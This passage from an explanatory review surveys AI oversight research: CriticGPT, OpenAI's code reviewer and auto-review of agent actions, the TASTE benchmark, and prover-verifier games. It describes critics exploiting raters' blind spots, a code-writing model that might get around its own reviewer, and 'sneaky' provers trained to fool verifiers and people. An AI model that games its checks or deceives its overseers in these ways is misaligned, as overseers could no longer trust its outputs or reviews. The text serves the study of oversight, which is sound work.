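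When people worked with CriticGPT, they started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mostly helped by filtering out bad ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the teams' critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own, but were no more comprehensive. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but contained more invented bugs.

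The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement. The critic chose the answers in the first group, so they may already have contained more mistakes. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect critiques. The result is better evidence that critics can help decide which answers should be checked again.

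### Do better critiques lead to better judgements?

CriticGPT was meant to produce better ratings and, through them, better models. McAleese and colleagues did not test either step in full. Training one model with assisted ratings and another without was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also noted that it might not, because critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. If a critic always objects to some harmless coding habit, raters may start marking it down, and the reward model will learn to penalise it. Occasional mistakes by different raters would do less damage, because they wouldn't all bias the ratings in the same way.

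An experiment in the paper's appendix was its only direct test of whether critiques help people tell right answers from wrong ones. McAleese and colleagues took hard programming-contest problems, for which a set of tests shows whether a solution works, and paired a working solution with a failing one. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power, since they had sampled many solutions to find a working one but only one critique for each. The critic was also an early version without the search.

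The programs in the training data were also short, averaging fewer than 400 tokens (word fragments), and the critic could not look through a larger project. The team did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to locate and explain. Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert more realistic ones. OpenAI did something similar in its work on prover-verifier games, training "sneaky" models to write convincing wrong solutions.

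CriticGPT still often invented bugs after training, and a rater who believes one will mark down good code. Training could make this worse because the reward came from a model of contractors' opinions, so the critic could learn to exploit their blind spots, just as the model it criticises can. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained similarly made up quotations for a weakened judge. CriticGPT's training offers some protection, because contractors knew about the inserted bug and could mark down a critique that missed it, but they had no such help in judging the critique's other complaints.

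### From CriticGPT to automated code review

When OpenAI launched CriticGPT, it planned to integrate the model into the rating process, The Decoder reported in *CriticGPT*. But a later OpenAI paper, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. Maja Trębacz had earlier designed CriticGPT's search. The paper covers a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models, which also write code. The reviewer can look through a whole project and run the code, and in OpenAI's tests both abilities helped it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms.

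By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, and programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments.

The reviewer also settles part of the question that McAleese and colleagues had left open, about how to balance missed bugs against invented ones. Trębacz and colleagues decided to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that keeps wasting their time. They describe the value of a comment as:

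value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. In training, catching bugs matters more than avoiding false alarms, and an automated checker can be oversensitive because no programmer has to read its objections. OpenAI treats reviewing code for programmers and checking it during training as separate tasks.

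The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so it may miss its own mistakes or learn to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. They took this to mean the reviewer was about equally effective on both kinds of code.

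These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Another test used bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with far less computation than it takes to write the code, which supports the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. But when the researchers cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The test also left out bugs that nobody had noticed, which matter most here. Trębacz and colleagues also see over-reliance as a serious risk, because teams may treat a clean review as proof that code is safe.

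CriticGPT advised a person who made the decision, but OpenAI has since built a reviewer that makes the decision itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take a coding agent outside its restricted environment. Previously, users had to approve such actions themselves or give the coding agent full access.

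### Judging work that has no tests

OpenAI chose code partly because people can agree on whether a bug is real. It also expected a future AI research assistant to do a lot of programming as part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. Much of that research has no test to settle whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether models can judge such ideas anyway. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers to score them. Their benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussing them with a colleague, strongly preferred one to the other.

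The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of around ten points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best.

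Models do much better at research when experiments give them a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods against ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these problems significantly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models design experiments for a fixed research problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half the computing power.

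TASTE measures preferences between proposals, not the quality of critiques, so a model that scores badly on it might still point out a useful flaw. But TASTE suggests that training a critic for research proposals would be difficult. Researchers' first judgements agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and Baig and colleagues found clear agreement only after discussion and among judgements made with strong confidence. OpenAI had a similar problem with critiques of ordinary code, and solved much of it by inserting bugs. Someone could similarly insert a statistical error into a research proposal, but how to insert a known flaw is much less clear when the disagreement is over whether the research is worth doing.

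## Prover-verifier games and solutions that people can check

Prover-verifier games change how a model writes its answers so that people can check them more easily, whereas a critic helps people judge an answer already written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, started from evidence that ordinary training can make answers harder to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

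OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how easily and accurately a reader can check whether a solution is correct. A legible solution only has to let the reader confirm that the answer follows, so it need not describe how the model found it.

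### Completeness and soundness

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original game. A strong but untrusted network, the prover, sends a message to a weaker, trusted network, the verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when that is wrong. In one small test, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

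Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play matters. If the prover must fix its strategy first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier could use any informative pattern to pick out the "no" cases. If the verifier commits to a rule first, before seeing the question, it can choose one that no false proof satisfies. The prover can then do no better than to send a real proof whenever one exists.

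School mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the prover must find an answer as well as argue for it. Kirchner and colleagues also gave the prover two roles, helpful and sneaky. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and s(x) a sneaky prover's. The verifier's score v(x, z) runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely solution z is to be correct. The function correct(x, z) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The game aims at two properties:

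- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions. In symbols, ∀x: correct(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. In symbols, ∀s ∀x: correct(x, s(x)) = 0 ⇒ v(x, s(x)) = 0, where ⇒ means "implies".

A verifier fails the soundness test if it accepts everything and the completeness test if it rejects everything. Real models never achieve either property perfectly, so the goal of the experiments was a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool.

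### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and added about 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT. They kept half the problems for training the verifier and half for training the prover. Each round goes as follows:

1. Provers from earlier rounds write solutions to the verifier's problems, and a program marks each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one.
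2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Developers train reward models in much the same way, but here known answers replace human choices.
3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on its own half of the problems. A prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. The prover's new solutions join the material for training the next verifier. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

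A trick that fooled one verifier should therefore fail against the next, which has seen examples of it.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role:

- reward = V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- reward = −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role
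- reward = −1, if V′ is zero or less

In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. All but the last of the solutions in this table are based on ones that OpenAI published, and the scores are invented.

| Role | Solution | Score | Average | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
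| Sneaky | 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sneaky | 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky | 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

In round 1, the sneaky prover gave the answer 36 in a solution with a plain arithmetic mistake. In round 3, it gave the answer 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, but the solution is based on a misreading of the question, which a hurried reader could more easily miss.

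As the last row shows, the rule oddly penalises a sneaky prover less for a convincing right answer than for an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because giving priority to the role worked badly. When the role came first, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. They suspect that a verifier can then succeed by recognising the style, without learning to spot mistakes.

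### What the tests found

In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had been trained on human-written derivations. OpenAI reports that the prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness.

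Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the original accuracy figures as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training.

For the human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance. They also left out problems for which the models had produced only right or only wrong solutions, so the results provide little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

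People benefited even though nobody rated the solutions for clarity during training. The pressure to be clear came from a small model, and the clarity carried over to human readers. This makes the method attractive where human ratings are scarce or unreliable.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept working until round 4.

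Results were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote unreadable solutions. One of them answered the question about Shawna's father by repeatedly promising to introduce "useful notations" and concluding that somebody had paid 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check a solution at all, in which case the prover gains nothing by writing clearly.

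Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of both failures.

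The evidence on how well people judge sneaky solutions is weaker. Contractors grew less accurate over the rounds, which suggests that tricks developed against a small model also work on people. But this was a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have made it look smaller than it would otherwise have been. The human data on the equally large verifier come from the same pilot.

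### How far the results reach

All the training used one kind of problem, with short and fairly standard solutions. The method also needs known correct answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover in both roles, but developers least need help with oversight on tasks where they already have the answers. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model through debate in 2026 using rewards from a weaker model's votes instead of known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many tasks with known answers would stay legible on tasks without them, but they did not test this.

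The program that marks solutions checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 45 through two mistakes that cancel out would count as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept it. The contractors, however, had to judge the whole solution.

Judging a school problem in 45 seconds is also an imperfect stand-in for judging work beyond one's ability. A contractor with ten minutes could probably work through a messy solution or solve the problem themselves, but someone reading a proof in an unfamiliar field might not follow it however clearly the model wrote it. The experiment shows that the game makes solutions quicker to check, which is useful, but it leaves open whether the game can help people check work that would otherwise be too hard for them.

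Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier moves first, the game's equilibria, where no player gains by changing strategy, are the outcomes that satisfy completeness and soundness. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, so the prover will find a wrong solution that convinces the verifier if one exists. A trained language model finds only some such solutions. A verifier may therefore seem sound just because the prover missed a weakness that a stronger or differently trained model might later exploit.

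### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the legibility tax might be too pessimistic because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second model to turn its work into a clear justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning itself, which they feared might teach a model to hide its intentions.

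Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution. In its faithful role, the translator is rewarded for a convincing solution with the same answer as the solver's. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must write a convincing solution with a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as in the original game.

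They tested the system on 1,024 school mathematics problems, using Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say may be another main cause of its low score.

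They also didn't test whether people could judge the translator's solutions more accurately, though the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The experiment shows that a second model can preserve accuracy, but not how much legibility it adds.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The original requires the prover to be correct every time, while theirs requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. This is more realistic, but a translator that always keeps the solver's answer will produce a solution supporting a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, which was 43% of the time here. The system then depends on the verifier or a human reader to catch the error.

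### Letting the verifier ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) criticises the form of the game that Kirchner and colleagues took from Anil and colleagues. In this form, the prover sends a single message and the verifier cannot reply. If the verifier must never accept a false claim, the game can only settle problems in NP, those with proofs that are quick to check. Debate can in theory settle much harder problems.

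Allowing a small chance of error normally makes interactive proofs more powerful, but in prover-verifier games it means that an equilibrium no longer guarantees a reliable verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a game with four possible inputs in which a reliable way of checking exists, yet the verifier's best strategy is unreliable. That strategy is best because it performs well on average, and it does better on a common input by being less accurate on three rarer ones.

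Their alternative lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds and is designed to perform well in the worst case. In one test, the verifier must decide whether two networks of points have the same structure. It can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which it couldn't do if only the prover could send messages.

They also tested whether models could tell if a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Questioning over several rounds improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, a revised training method made the lone verifier much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive methods changed only slightly. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from comparing against a badly trained baseline.

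Kirchner and colleagues also expected more rounds to help. The one-message limit probably made little difference to their results, because a school mathematics solution fits easily in one message. It would matter more for problems whose full argument is too long to write out, the kind debate was designed for.

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games, including their own, train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the same model is trained both to explain clearly and to deceive.

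### Reports of a "universal verifier"

In 2025, press reports said OpenAI was using something similar on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, drawing on reporting by The Information, described a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's answers, even in creative writing. It said OpenAI had also used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

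OpenAI's researchers gave a more general account in public. Noam Brown, in comments reproduced by Willison, wrote that new techniques had made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with Brown and two colleagues, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, describes general-purpose reinforcement learning on such tasks. These statements fit the press report but do not confirm it. The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* questions whether a universal verifier was the key to the result and gives more weight to models' ability to estimate their own uncertainty.

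The link to the 2024 game is even weaker, and the idea that the universal verifier developed from prover-verifier games is speculation. The Decoder does not mention such a link, and a model can grade another model's answers without a sneaky prover or any attempt to make the answers legible.

A program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. A learned verifier therefore matters most for informal reasoning, such as OpenAI's Olympiad solutions, which were in ordinary language.
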